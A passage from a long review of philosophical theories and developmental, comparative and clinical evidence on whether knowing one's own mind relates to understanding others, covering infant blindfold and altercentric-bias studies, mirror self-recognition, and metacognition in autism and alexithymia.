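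Nichols and Stich also complain that Gopnik never explains what evidence children use when they apply their theory to themselves. It can't just be their own behavior, because people can say what they are thinking while sitting still. In one line of research, people multiply 36 by 24 while thinking aloud, and the steps they report can be checked against the steps the calculation requires. In another, people judge whether two letters, such as R and P, are in alphabetical order. They report running through part of the alphabet, and the more letters they say they went through, the longer they took. Gopnik suggested there might also be a vague inner signal, which she called "the Cartesian buzz". Nichols and Stich reasonably ask how someone could learn from a buzz that they want to spend next Christmas in Paris.

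Carruthers's theory can account for the results of thinking-aloud studies. People do sums and recite the alphabet largely in inner speech, which he thinks the mindreading faculty can access. Someone who wonders about Christmas may hear "Paris" in their head and interpret that as a wish. The studies therefore count against the idea that we know ourselves only by watching our behavior, but not against Carruthers's theory.

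### Bogdan's claim that others come first

In *Why Self-Ascriptions Are Difficult and Develop Late*, the philosopher Radu Bogdan argues that Gopnik is wrong about the timing and that children understand other people's attitudes before their own. In his sense, a girl who wants a cookie understands her desire only if she grasps that it is *about* the cookie, which is a relation between her mental state and something in the world. Feeling the desire and knowing that she wants a cookie are not enough. Bogdan compares the difference to that between a parrot, which can associate a word with an object, and a child, who understands that the word refers to it.

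Mistakes are the best test of this, because we know that we were aiming at something when we realize that we missed it. Bogdan therefore concentrates on past false beliefs. He argues that children find other people's false beliefs easier than their own because they can see other people's relations to the world. A child who watched Maxi look at the cupboard as he put his chocolate there can remember that. But nobody sees their own believing, so when the child tries to recall what they thought was in the crayon box, they remember only crayons, not believing anything about them.

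According to Bogdan, children overcome this only when they develop autobiographical memory, from about the age of four, and can remember having thought something. Around then they also begin to hold several conflicting representations in mind at once, and have to keep track of what each one represents to control their own thinking. He thinks their sense that their thoughts are about things grows out of this self-control rather than out of mindreading. So Bogdan and Carruthers both deny that self-knowledge comes first, but they disagree about where it comes from.

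Bogdan also gives reasons to expect children to attend to other people first. Our ancestors' most pressing problems probably involved other people, whose faces and eyes they could observe. Congenitally blind children take longer to understand other minds, which suggests that such visible cues matter. In *Our Own Minds* (2010), he adds that to learn the practices of the adults around them, as they must, children need to understand how adults relate to those practices. The idea that others come first also fits reports of an altercentric bias in infants, in which other people's perspectives override their own.

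Bogdan's developmental evidence is thinner, and he calls it sketchy and contested. He cites estimates that children attribute false beliefs to others between three and four, and to themselves between four and five. Children also understand other people's desires at around two, but a year later they still don't grasp that their own past desires have changed. That comparison is unfair, because remembering a past desire is harder than recognizing a current one. A good test would ask children about themselves and other people in the same story, after the same delay.

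Bogdan's claim excludes feelings, as well as current or very recent states that people recognize from how the states feel or what they are about. So even if he is right, a child could know that they are angry or thirsty before they understand their own past beliefs, and this might help them recognize anger or thirst in others.

### A mechanism that only reads oneself

Nichols and Stich think that detecting our own attitudes is much simpler than any of these theories suggests. They picture the mind as having a "Belief Box" that holds everything a person believes and a "Desire Box" that holds everything the person wants. To these they add a Monitoring Mechanism, which works in three steps:

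1. It copies a representation from the Belief Box, such as "it will rain".
2. It puts the copy into a frame: "I believe that it will rain".
3. It puts the result back in the Belief Box.

It does the same for desires, intentions and imaginings, with a different frame for each. None of this requires knowledge of how minds work. Nichols and Stich tentatively add similar mechanisms for reporting what we see and hear, but say they have little idea how these would work.

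Mindreading can't work this way, because Nora has no access to her brother's Belief Box. She has to detect his beliefs from what he does and says, using a general theory of minds. She uses the same theory to reason about what a belief will lead to, whether the belief is his or her own. So self-knowledge and mindreading rely on separate ways of detecting mental states but the same way of reasoning about them.

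Given this distinction, getting better at noticing what she believes and wants won't help Nora read her brother, but she can apply general knowledge, such as that people in a bad mood remember more bad things, to both him and herself. So if a study finds that "self-knowledge training" improves mindreading, the improvement could come from general facts about psychology that participants learned during the training.

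In their view, the Monitoring Mechanism is innate and starts working long before children have a full theory of mind. Either it or mindreading could break down while the other survives. Their theory also easily explains why we can usually say what we think without any idea of how we know.

The theory has difficulty explaining confabulation about attitudes. Nichols and Stich allow that people sometimes use their theory of minds on themselves, and that it may then give a different answer from the Monitoring Mechanism. They leave the question of which answer prevails to future research. Carruthers objects that anyone who proposes two methods has to explain when people use each of them, and that nobody has done so in a way that fits all the evidence. Students who have just written about tuition fees should have their opinion of the fees readily available, so the Monitoring Mechanism should be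 most likely to work then.

I think he has a point. A theory on which direct access gives way to interpretation whenever an experiment finds a mistake would be very hard to refute. But the objection depends on the students' reports being false. If they had really changed their minds, the mechanism might have been working perfectly. Carruthers's theory also has to explain why people are so often right about attitudes they haven't put into words or pictures, if there are such attitudes. He can say that a question prompts people to produce some inner speech, which they then interpret, but that too would be hard to refute.

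### Feelings of certainty without concepts of mind

The French philosopher Joëlle Proust argues for a different kind of separation. Nichols and Stich's mechanism produces thoughts about thoughts, such as "I believe that it will rain". Proust thinks that people and other animals can also monitor their thinking through feelings, without such thoughts. An answer feels right when it comes to mind quickly and easily, and doubtful when it comes slowly. These feelings can lead an animal to act, wait or look for more information, even if it has no concept of knowledge or belief.

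The animal evidence comes mostly from experiments in which animals can decline a test. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys an image and, after a delay, let them choose whether to take a memory test on it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining the test always earned a less appealing food pellet. The monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they could not decline. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no image. In other experiments, J. David Smith and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether a pattern was sparse or dense, and gave them a third option of skipping the trial. The monkeys skipped most often when the pattern was near the boundary between sparse and dense, much as people do.

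As far as researchers can tell, monkeys don't understand beliefs the way a five-year-old child does. If they can still monitor how well they are remembering, then some useful self-monitoring doesn't depend on mindreading, or at least not on the human kind.

In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers accepts that the monkeys are not just responding from habit, but denies that they are representing their own minds. He separates executive processes, which control other mental processes, from metarepresentational ones, which represent mental states as mental states. A monkey in the memory test could follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever image it can call up, and decline if no image comes. The rule is about what was on the screen, not about the monkey's memory. A person doing the same test would say "I opted out because I couldn't remember", but they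 could be adding that description afterwards.

His account of the skipped trials is similar. The monkey imagines pressing the "dense" key, which its past experience marks as unlikely to succeed. Pressing that key then seems unappealing, as does pressing the "sparse" key, so the monkey skips. The bad feeling is about an action in the world. This account fits the finding that monkeys skip less well when they have another demanding task at the same time, since rehearsing actions takes attention.

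Much of this disagreement is about what to call metacognition. Proust and Carruthers both agree that the feelings involve no concepts of mental states and that they guide behavior sensibly. But Proust thinks the feelings track how well the animal's thinking is going, while Carruthers thinks they track how good an action looks. One could reply to Carruthers that a process that assesses whether an answer is likely to be right, and changes strategy if it isn't, already does what most people mean by self-monitoring.

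Both views hold that an animal can act on its own uncertainty without reading minds. This agreement matters more than their differences for the relation between self-knowledge and understanding others, because it makes good use of confidence poor evidence of the sort of self-knowledge that might help with understanding others. In humans, the results could also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Carruthers predicts that people who have trouble representing mental states, as he thinks is often the case in autism and schizophrenia, will skip difficult trials as sensibly as anyone else but will be worse at rating how uncertain they are. He knew of no test of this when he wrote. If he is right, confidence ratings could show a link with mindreading that skipped trials would not, even in the same people.

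### What each view predicts

The table compares Goldman's self-first view, Carruthers's interpretive view, Gopnik's common theory and the separatist view of Nichols and Stich. Bogdan doesn't fit any of the columns, because he expects children to understand others before themselves but also expects that damage can affect either ability alone. Proust would add to the separatist column that feelings of certainty can work normally in someone who can't read minds.

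Some of the predictions do little to separate the four views. Judging oneself and judging others both take attention, memory and language, so all four views allow for some overlap in the brain. For the same reason, they all allow for some interference in dual-task experiments, which test whether a demanding task in one area disrupts the other. Carruthers's view and Gopnik's are also hard to tell apart by their predictions, because they differ mainly over what evidence people use about themselves and whether the ability to interpret it is a theory that children work out. Training studies separate the views best, if researchers distinguish practice at noticing one's own states from lessons about how minds work.

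| | Self-first | Interpretive | Common theory | Separatist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Order in childhood** | Children identify their own states first | Children can't identify their own attitudes before they can read minds; after that, richer evidence may make their own easier | Children come to understand each kind of state in themselves and others at about the same age | Children detect their own current states early; reasoning about anyone's states comes later |
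| **Impairment** | Poor introspection harms the reading of others; someone could still introspect well and read others badly | Damage to mindreading harms knowledge of one's own attitudes; loss of inner speech or imagery could harm self-knowledge alone | A poor theory of minds harms both | Either ability can fail alone, though poor reasoning about minds affects both |
| **Brain overlap** | Reading others uses the regions that identify one's own states, plus others for imagining | The same regions interpret self and others, with extra input from inner speech and imagery | The same regions apply the theory to self and others | Separate regions detect one's own states; shared ones reason about them |
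| **Training** | Better introspection helps with reading others, mainly those who are similar | Practice at interpreting attitudes helps with both; closer attention to inner speech helps only with oneself | Learning a new idea about minds helps with both | Practice at noticing one's own states helps only with oneself; learning how minds work helps with both |

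## Which ability comes first in childhood

Goldman's view implies that children know their own mental states first, Bogdan's implies that they understand other people's first, and Gopnik's implies that they come to understand both together. Some evidence seems to support each order, partly because researchers have tested very different abilities. For example, an infant might learn from wearing a blindfold that other people can't see through it, years before she can remember that she was wrong about what was in a box.

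### Children's own past beliefs and other people's

In 1988 Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a candy box that turned out to hold pencils. They asked the children what they had thought was in the box before looking inside, and what another child would think was in it. Three-year-olds often said "pencils" to both questions, and five-year-olds mostly got both right. In their meta-analysis of false-belief studies, Wellman, Cross and Watson found that children did about equally well on questions about their own earlier beliefs and about someone else's.

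Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025), in *Thinking about thinking*, found much the same when they followed 52 Scottish children from an average age of just under four to just under five. They asked as many questions about the child's own states as about those of a puppet or the experimenter. In one task, the child drew a missing tail on a picture of a mouse. The experimenter then removed the upper of two transparent sheets, which made the tail look like the string of a balloon, and asked whether the child had meant to draw a tail or a string. On other trials, the experimenter did the drawing and asked the same question about herself.

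The children's scores on questions about themselves and about others did not differ significantly at any of the three visits. Over the year, 27% of the children passed the questions about others first, 19% passed the questions about themselves first, 33% passed both at the same visit, and the rest passed neither. This counts against Bogdan's estimate that children attribute false beliefs to others about a year before they attribute them to themselves. The visits were six months apart, so a gap of a year should have shown up, though a gap of a month or two could easily go undetected with 52 children.

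The result does less to distinguish between the other views. A child who has seen the pencils can't introspect her earlier belief, because she no longer has it. Gopnik would say she applies one theory of minds to her past self and to the other child. Goldman could say she simulates both. Nichols and Stich's Monitoring Mechanism detects only current beliefs, so she would have to remember or work out her past ones in some other way. Whether the question is about her own past belief or the other child's belief, she also has to hold back the answer "pencils".

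Comparing children's knowledge of their own current beliefs with their knowledge of other people's would be more informative, but it is hard to do. A two-year-old who is asked what she thinks is in a closed candy box will say "candy", but this may be a report of her belief or just a statement about what is in the box.

### What infants learn from a blindfold

Researchers can get around some of these problems by giving infants a new experience and seeing whether they apply it to other people. Infants of 12 months often turn to see what a blindfolded adult is facing, as if the adult could see it. In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks let one group of 12-month-olds learn that a blindfold blocked their view. A second group saw and felt the blindfold without having it block their view, and a third tried one with a window in it. When a blindfolded adult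 then turned to face an object, the first group followed the adult's gaze significantly less than the other two.

By 18 months, infants usually don't follow the gaze of someone in a blindfold. In a second experiment, Meltzoff and Brooks had infants of this age wear a trick blindfold that looked opaque but that they could see through. These infants followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who had worn an ordinary blindfold.

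Atsushi Senju and colleagues used the same method to test whether 18-month-olds understand false beliefs. As *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes the experiment, infants first wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that looked identical. They then watched a puppet hide an object in a box. An actor put on the same kind of blindfold, and the puppet took the object away. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold expected the actor to behave as if the object were still in the box, and those who had worn the trick one did not. Both groups saw the same events, so the difference must have come from what they had learned about the blindfold.

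Senju's team measured where infants looked in anticipation of the actor's next move, and this kind of measure has a poor replication record. *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* (Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues, 2025) lists several failures to replicate findings that young children predict actions based on false beliefs. In its own experiment, 18-month-olds looked towards the object's real location whether or not the person on screen knew where it was. This result is a good reason to repeat Senju's experiment, though it isn't a failed replication, because the study didn't use blindfolds.

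Great apes may also use their own experience in this way. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fumihiro Kano and colleagues. Some apes learned that they could see through a barrier from close up, and others learned that a similar barrier was opaque at any distance. All then watched a video in which a man hid behind the barrier while someone else moved an object. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque were more likely to look where the man would wrongly expect the object to be. An earlier study had mixed results. Chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid that the experimenter couldn't see through, but their experience with opaque and see-through masks didn't affect whose gaze they followed.

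Lonardo and colleagues tried two versions with 92 pet dogs. The dogs learned that one of two colored tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. When they wanted to watch an experimenter on the far side of the room, 23 of the 32 dogs in the first version went to the transparent tunnel first, so most remembered which was which. But when the experimenter looked into one of the tunnels towards a bucket, the type of screen made no significant difference to where the dogs looked or went. In the second version, 60 other dogs could steal forbidden food, but they showed no preference for the piece behind the opaque screen. They may have had little reason to prefer one piece, since they could eat both and nobody stopped them.

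Adults can reason about what a blindfolded person believes, but they don't seem to do it automatically. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* (Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann, 2023) reports two experiments in which 234 adults watched films of a woman who put on a transparent or opaque blindfold before an object moved from one box to another. In one task, people pressed a button as soon as they saw where the object was. Earlier studies without blindfolds had found that people spot an object faster in an unexpected place if an onlooker believes it is there. Here the woman's belief made no difference to how fast people responded. In the laboratory version, where people tried on the blindfolds themselves, the Bayes factor was 0.08, so the data were about 13 times as likely without such an effect as with one.

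In the other task, people had to spot which box the woman reached into, and at first her belief did affect how fast they responded. In the laboratory they averaged 639 milliseconds when she reached for the empty box where she wrongly believed the object was, and 698 when she reached for the box that held it. So adults used what they knew about the blindfold when thinking about her actions. If they don't use that knowledge automatically, it would be surprising if 18-month-olds did, although the infants in Senju's study were also anticipating an action.

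### Self-knowledge or knowledge of an object

An infant who has worn a blindfold might reason that because she couldn't see through it, an adult wearing it can't either. Or she might just learn that nobody can see through that cloth. Meltzoff and Brooks's control groups show that touching the blindfold doesn't teach infants this, but no group learned that it was opaque without wearing it. Researchers could test this by letting infants watch the cloth hide a toy or a lamp without ever covering their own eyes. If those infants also stopped following a blindfolded adult's gaze, then infants wouldn't need to wear the blindfold to learn that it blocks sight. The trick blindfold would need a different control, because infants can't tell that it is transparent until they look through it from close up.

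But knowledge of the object can't be enough. The dogs knew which tunnel they themselves could see through, but they didn't apply this to the experimenter, or at least didn't act on it. Lonardo and colleagues also point out that a barrier is opaque or transparent only in relation to someone's eyes. So an infant who learns about a blindfold learns something, however simple, about seeing.

Even if infants reason from their own case, they are using their experience rather than any detailed knowledge of their minds. An infant could just assume that what happened to her will happen to the adult. The blindfold experiments therefore support the first-person learning in Meltzoff's "like me" hypothesis. They also partly support Goldman's simulation theory, but not his claim that we have to identify our own mental states by introspection. To test that claim, researchers could let infants choose between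 the two blindfolds before a game that requires sight. If only the infants who avoided the opaque one drew the right conclusion about the adult, knowledge of their own seeing would look more important.

### When infants remember what someone else saw

The psychologist Victoria Southgate thinks that young infants don't start from their own perspective. She argues that they have little or no sense of themselves and can't do much for themselves, so they benefit from remembering what other people attend to. If she is right, infants should sometimes show an altercentric bias, remembering an object as being where someone else last saw it even if they have since watched it move.

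Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested 351 infants of 8 and 12 months across several versions of an animated film. A ball went behind one screen and then behind another. One screen then dropped to show an empty space, and the researchers timed how long the infants looked at it, since infants tend to look longer at something they didn't expect. When nobody else was watching, 8-month-olds looked longer if the ball was missing from the second location, where it should have been. But when a woman in the film had watched only the first move, they looked longer if it was missing from the first location. The effect was −0.33 on a logarithmic scale of looking time, with an 89% credible interval from −0.50 to −0.16. This estimate combines an original sample of 32 infants with an identical replication of the same size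 by the same laboratory.

Tebbe and colleagues found the same error at 9 months by measuring infants' pupils, which widen with surprise or effort. When the woman had missed the move, infants' pupils widened by an average of 1.5% if the object reappeared where it really was, and by 0.1% if it reappeared in its old location (Bayes factor 15.7). The researchers tested 97 infants of this age, about 60 of whom provided usable data for each outcome. This replicates the earlier finding with a different measure, although Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann worked on both studies.

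The table shows where infants of different ages seemed to expect the object.

| Age | When the woman missed the last move | When she saw where it ended up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (Manea and colleagues) | Its old location | No clear expectation |
| 9 months (Tebbe and colleagues) | Its old location | No clear expectation |
| 12 months (Manea and colleagues) | No clear expectation | Its real location, on one of two measures |
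| 18 months (Tebbe and colleagues) | Its real location | Its real location, judging by their gaze but not their pupils |

The results in the right-hand column don't fit Southgate's theory well. If infants remember best what they have seen together with someone else, the youngest ones should have done well when the woman saw everything. Distraction by another person in the scene seems an unlikely explanation, because it should leave infants with no clear expectation rather than the wrong one. The 8-month-olds also watched the ball's second move for about 82% of the time, whether or not the woman had been present for the first move.

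Still, an infant who misremembers a ball as being where someone else saw it isn't mindreading. She doesn't know that anyone has a false belief, because she holds the same one herself. Southgate suggested that the error could nonetheless help infants predict what other people will do. Tebbe and colleagues tested this and found no relation between the error and infants' predictions. At 9 months, infants showed no sign of expecting the woman to search where she had last seen the object.

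These results count against the idea that infants start with their own view of a scene and project it onto others. They fit Bogdan's suggestion that infants attend to other people first. But his main claim is about understanding attitudes, and these infants may not understand anyone's attitudes, including their own.

### Recognizing oneself in a mirror

If Southgate is right, the bias should fade as infants develop a sense of self. The usual test for this sense is to secretly put a spot of color on the child's nose and then show the child a mirror. At around 18 months, many children begin to touch their own face rather than the reflection.

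In *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) gave this test and a memory task to infants of about 18 months. For the memory task, an experimenter showed each infant a series of new toys, saying that some were for the infant and others were for a puppet called Sven. Later, the infants saw each toy on a screen beside a slightly altered version. If they consistently looked longer at one of the two, they must have remembered the original well enough to tell it from the altered version.

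The 37 infants who didn't recognize themselves spent about 53% of their looking time on the familiar version of Sven's toys and close to 50% on the familiar version of their own. For the 34 who did recognize themselves, the figures were about 48% and 52%. The Bayes factor for the group difference was 4.3, which is moderate evidence, and the effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.08. The groups barely differed in age or self-control, so the recognizers were probably not simply more mature.

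Only half of this pattern has been replicated. In a second experiment, 82 children aged 20 to 40 months remembered their own toys (Bayes factor 6.8) but not the other character's. Nearly all children of this age recognize themselves, so the experiment couldn't retest the other half, in which non-recognizers remembered only Sven's toys. The researchers hadn't predicted that half of the pattern, because they had expected non-recognizers simply to show no preference for their own toys.

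*Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict* (Yeung, Askitis and colleagues, 2022) compared 25 recognizers and 25 non-recognizers, all about 18 months old. The children watched a ball move while a curtain hid it from a woman. The ball either went into another box or left the scene. As the children waited for the woman to act, the recognizers' pupils were wider than the non-recognizers' for about a second, which the researchers took as a sign that the recognizers noticed the conflict between what they knew and what she knew. The difference was significant when the ball stayed in the scene, as a reminder of where it really was, but not when it left.

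This evidence is weaker than it first looks. Yeung and colleagues planned two main analyses. The one that averaged pupil size over longer periods found nothing, and in both, the difference between the groups did not depend significantly on where the ball went. They also excluded the few trials in which the woman knew where the ball was. Without those trials, it is hard to tell whether recognizers were responding to a conflict or just trying harder to anticipate what she would do.

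Neither group correctly predicted where the woman would reach. Southgate's theory implies that non-recognizers should have done better, since they have less of a perspective of their own to get in the way. But when the ball stayed in the scene, they looked first at the correct box only 36% of the time, significantly less than chance. Tebbe and colleagues also looked for a link between mirror recognition and performance on their memory task, but had too little data to tell.

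If the link between mirror recognition and conflict is real, a growing sense of self may at first make other people's perspectives harder to handle. This would count against the simplest version of the claim that better self-knowledge improves mindreading. But recognizing your face is very different from knowing what you believe, so the link would be weak evidence for or against Goldman's or Carruthers's views. Researchers could better test Southgate's view by following the same infants from 8 to 24 months and checking whether each child's memory bias changes when that child begins to recognize themselves, at whatever age that happens.

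### Certainty at four and mindreading at five

The most direct evidence that self-knowledge comes first is from the study that followed 52 Scottish children. Symeonidou and colleagues asked about past beliefs and also tested whether children could tell how sure they were. A child looked at two blurred drawings, pointed to the one that showed, say, a duck, and then pointed to a picture of a child who looked either sure or unsure. The score was the percentage of "sure" answers that were right minus the percentage that were wrong.

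At the first visit, 80% of the children passed this test by scoring above zero, compared with 52% on tests of self-control and 19% on mindreading. One self-control test required them to obey a nice knight and ignore a mean dragon. Certainty scores at the first visit correlated at 0.38 with children's understanding of other people a year later, and at 0.28 with their understanding of their own past states. Further analysis suggested that the link was indirect, with certainty monitoring predicting self-control, which in turn predicted mindreading.

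Symeonidou and colleagues propose that children first notice their own mental states, which gives them the concept of mental states, and that they can think about other people's once they have enough self-control to set their own aside. This is close to Goldman's view, though it doesn't require children to simulate every time they think about someone else.

However, the certainty score mixes self-knowledge with skill at recognizing ducks. On average, the children picked the right drawing on about 7 of the 10 trials. A child who did that and said "sure" every time would score 70 − 30 = 40 and pass easily, without monitoring anything. Measures of metacognitive efficiency are meant to correct for the same problem in adults. Certainty monitoring may seem to come first partly because the drawings were easy.

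The correlations are also inconsistent. Certainty scores at the second visit were unrelated to mindreading six months later (−0.01 for self and 0.05 for others), and barely related to the same children's certainty scores at the first visit (0.08). Symeonidou and colleagues attribute this to noise and to how little the children varied, which is plausible for a test with ten trials. But the same noise makes it risky to rely on the scores from the one visit that did predict mindreading. The first link in the proposed chain is also weak, since the correlation between certainty scores at the first visit and self-control at the second was only 0.22 and not significant.

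The pattern may not hold everywhere. A later study, described by the University of Dundee, compared 56 Scottish and 56 Japanese children aged three to six. Certainty monitoring and self-control predicted mindreading in Scotland but not in Japan. The Japanese children had better self-control but did worse on the mindreading tests. If this is right, certainty monitoring might be one route to understanding others without being a prerequisite for it. But the study tested each child only once, so it can't show which ability came first in either country.

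Studies of older children find links in both directions. Symeonidou and colleagues cite several in which mindreading at four predicted what children later knew about how memory works, and one in which mindreading at five predicted how well they understood their own learning at eight. In another, certainty monitoring at six predicted mindreading at seven. So mindreading may develop after a simple sense of how sure one is, but before general knowledge about one's own mind. Nichols and Stich could explain most of this, but would find it harder to explain why detecting one's own states better should improve mindreading.

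An experiment could distinguish these possibilities better than another correlational study. Researchers could randomly assign three-year-olds to practice judging how sure they are, hear stories about people with mistaken beliefs, play self-control games, or do something unrelated. If Goldman is right, practice at judging certainty should help children understand others, provided that this is the kind of self-knowledge he has in mind. Nichols and Stich would expect it to help only with judging certainty. If Gopnik is right, the stories should help children understand their own past beliefs as much as other people's. If the self-control games helped children understand others as much as the certainty practice did, there would be no need to give self-knowledge a special role in explaining the Scottish result.

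## Whether poor self-knowledge goes with poor understanding of others in autism, alexithymia and brain injury

Studies of children can show whether self-knowledge or mindreading appears first, but not whether either can exist without the other. To find that out, researchers study people who are unusually poor at one of them. If people with poor self-knowledge are also poor at mindreading, one ability may depend on the other, or both may depend on something else. The best evidence that the abilities are separate is a double dissociation, in which some people are poor only at self-knowledge and others only at mindreading.

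The difficulty of the tests can mislead researchers in either direction. Suppose self-knowledge and mindreading rest on a single ability, which an illness slightly weakens. Scores might fall from 98% to 95% on an easy test of self-knowledge and from 80% to 60% on a hard test of mindreading. A small study would detect only the larger fall, and the abilities would look separate. A double dissociation is much harder to explain this way, because the harder test should show the larger fall in every group. But if both tests are hard, anyone who tires easily or has trouble with long instructions will do badly on both, and two unrelated abilities will look connected.

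### Autism and confidence

Autism is the usual test case because autistic people score lower, on average, on mindreading tests. *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis that put the gap at 0.88 standard deviations. Carruthers expects autistic people to have trouble knowing their own attitudes too. Goldman, like Nichols and Stich, has cited autism as a case in which people know their own minds but have difficulty understanding other people's. If autistic people had difficulty with both, Goldman could still argue that poor introspection makes it harder for them to read others, but the separatist view would be harder to defend.

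Nicholson's team, which included Carruthers, tested his prediction about autism. As he predicted, autistic adults skipped difficult trials as sensibly as non-autistic adults but were worse at rating how sure they were. In both groups, skill at rating confidence correlated with mindreading scores, but skill at skipping did not. A later study by the same team, which also used dual tasks, again linked mindreading to confidence ratings but not to skipping. This is good evidence that the two tasks measure different things. But rating confidence requires words and skipping doesn't, so the link with mindreading might partly reflect how easily people put judgments into words.

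Van der Plas, Mason and colleagues (2021), in *Computations of confidence are modulated by mentalizing ability*, ran a larger test with 477 people from the general population. People who were better at mindreading had higher metacognitive efficiency, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate their choices were. In a second study, 40 autistic people scored lower on both mindreading and metacognitive efficiency than non-autistic people of similar age, gender, IQ and education.

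People tend to be less confident in answers that took them longer, and van der Plas and colleagues found that mindreading ability predicted how closely a person's confidence followed their speed. Good mindreaders may therefore judge their own performance well because they interpret their own behavior well, as Carruthers would expect. The correlation between these two abilities gives little reason to think that introspection improves mindreading.

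*Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) is harder to interpret. On each of 50 trials, 39 students judged which of two images had more dots, then bet up to five counters on their answer. The researchers scored the bets with a gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people bet more when they are right. Students with more autistic traits tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.32), but the scores were unrelated to how well students read emotions from photographs of eyes (−0.04).

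In a second experiment, 21 adults with an autism diagnosis averaged 0.37 and 20 non-autistic adults averaged 0.44, a small and non-significant difference. When a person bet different amounts on a right and a wrong answer, the larger bet was on the right answer about 69% of the time in the autistic group and 72% in the non-autistic group. Autistic participants took longer to place their bets (2.09 seconds against 1.83) but were no slower at judging the images.

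Autistic traits predicted worse betting, which is odd because people with a diagnosis bet about as well as anyone else. Carpenter and colleagues think that autistic adults worked out their bets by deliberate reasoning, which took longer but was about as accurate. As evidence, they note that doing better on a mindreading test was strongly linked to betting faster among non-autistic adults (−0.73) but only weakly among autistic adults (−0.19). For the test, the researchers stopped a short film at intervals and asked what a character was thinking or feeling.

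A simpler explanation is that the study was too small. With about 20 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and would usually have missed anything much smaller. The result therefore rules out a very large impairment in autistic adults, but not a moderate one.

*A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. Overall, autistic participants were moderately less accurate about their own performance, but the difference was small among adults. Across studies, results ranged from 1.43 standard deviations worse than the comparison group to 0.96 better. The tasks also varied widely, from predicting which words one would remember to estimating one's test score. Carpenter and Williams suggest that some autistic children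 outgrow their difficulties or learn to get around them.

Some newer studies have found a metacognitive advantage in autistic people. Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, tested 33 autistic people and a matched group on mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The autistic participants made more mistakes but had higher metacognitive efficiency. This measure is adjusted for task performance, and if the adjustment is imperfect, a group that does worse at the task can look more efficient than it is.

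Fazioli, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual meta-uncertainty reveals enhanced calibration of sensory confidence in autism*, avoided this problem because both groups were about equally good at the task. Participants sorted tilted striped patterns into two categories and rated their confidence. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how consistently each person judged their own uncertainty. When participants had to judge from the patterns alone, autistic participants were 0.9 standard deviations more consistent. The groups did not differ significantly in two other experiments, in which one category was more common or earned more points.

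That advantage rests on 21 autistic and 30 non-autistic people, because the researchers left out those whose scores the model couldn't estimate reliably. Men also made up 79% of the study's autistic participants but 19% of the others. Even so, it is hard to argue that autism brings a general difficulty in judging one's own performance. *Facing up to others’ emotions* comes closest to testing self-knowledge and mindreading together. It compared how well 63 autistic and 67 non-autistic adults could tell when they had misread an emotion in someone's face, and found no evidence of a difference.

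A clear dissociation would require the same people to judge themselves well and read others badly. None of this evidence shows that, and an autism diagnosis doesn't guarantee that someone reads others badly.

### Whether autistic people misread everyone

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people go both ways. He called this the "double empathy problem". Most mindreading tests use non-autistic actors and count non-autistic people's answers as correct, so an autistic person's low score might reflect unfamiliarity with non-autistic people.

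In 2016, Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues tested how well non-autistic people can interpret autistic people's reactions. They filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to things an experimenter did, such as telling them a joke or keeping them waiting. Non-autistic viewers then tried to work out from each film what the experimenter had done. They did worse when the person on screen was autistic.

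Simulation theory easily explains why people misread those who respond differently from them, since simulation relies on one's own responses. But a mismatch between people can't explain lower metacognitive efficiency, because judging one's own answers about dots doesn't involve anyone else. If autistic people's low mindreading scores came mainly from such a mismatch, their low metacognitive efficiency would need another cause, and finding the two together would be weak evidence of a common ability.

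How much the mismatch matters is still uncertain. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, and chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more details than chains of either group alone. A larger study by Crompton's team in 2025, with 311 people, found no significant difference. Retelling a story also tests communication more than mindreading.

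### Alexithymia

People who can tell whether their own answers are right may still have little idea what they feel. If introspecting a feeling helps us recognize it in others, as Goldman thinks, people with alexithymia should be worse at recognizing other people's emotions.

In 2013 the psychologists Geoffrey Bird and Richard Cook proposed that many of the emotional difficulties usually attributed to autism are due to alexithymia. A meta-analysis by Emma Kinnaird and colleagues estimated that about half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 5% of other people. If Bird and Cook are right, autistic people without alexithymia should recognize emotions as well as anyone else, and non-autistic people with alexithymia should have trouble recognizing them.

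*No Words for Feelings?* (Alkan Härtwig, Aust and colleagues, 2020) describes two imaging studies that gave some early support to a link between poor self-knowledge and poor understanding of others. Both looked at the anterior insula, a brain region involved in sensing the state of one's own body. Giorgia Silani and colleagues found that alexithymia predicted activity there better than autism did. Bird and colleagues found that alexithymia predicted the response of the left anterior insula in both autistic and non-autistic people as they empathized with someone else's suffering. But neither result shows that people with alexithymia misjudge what others feel.

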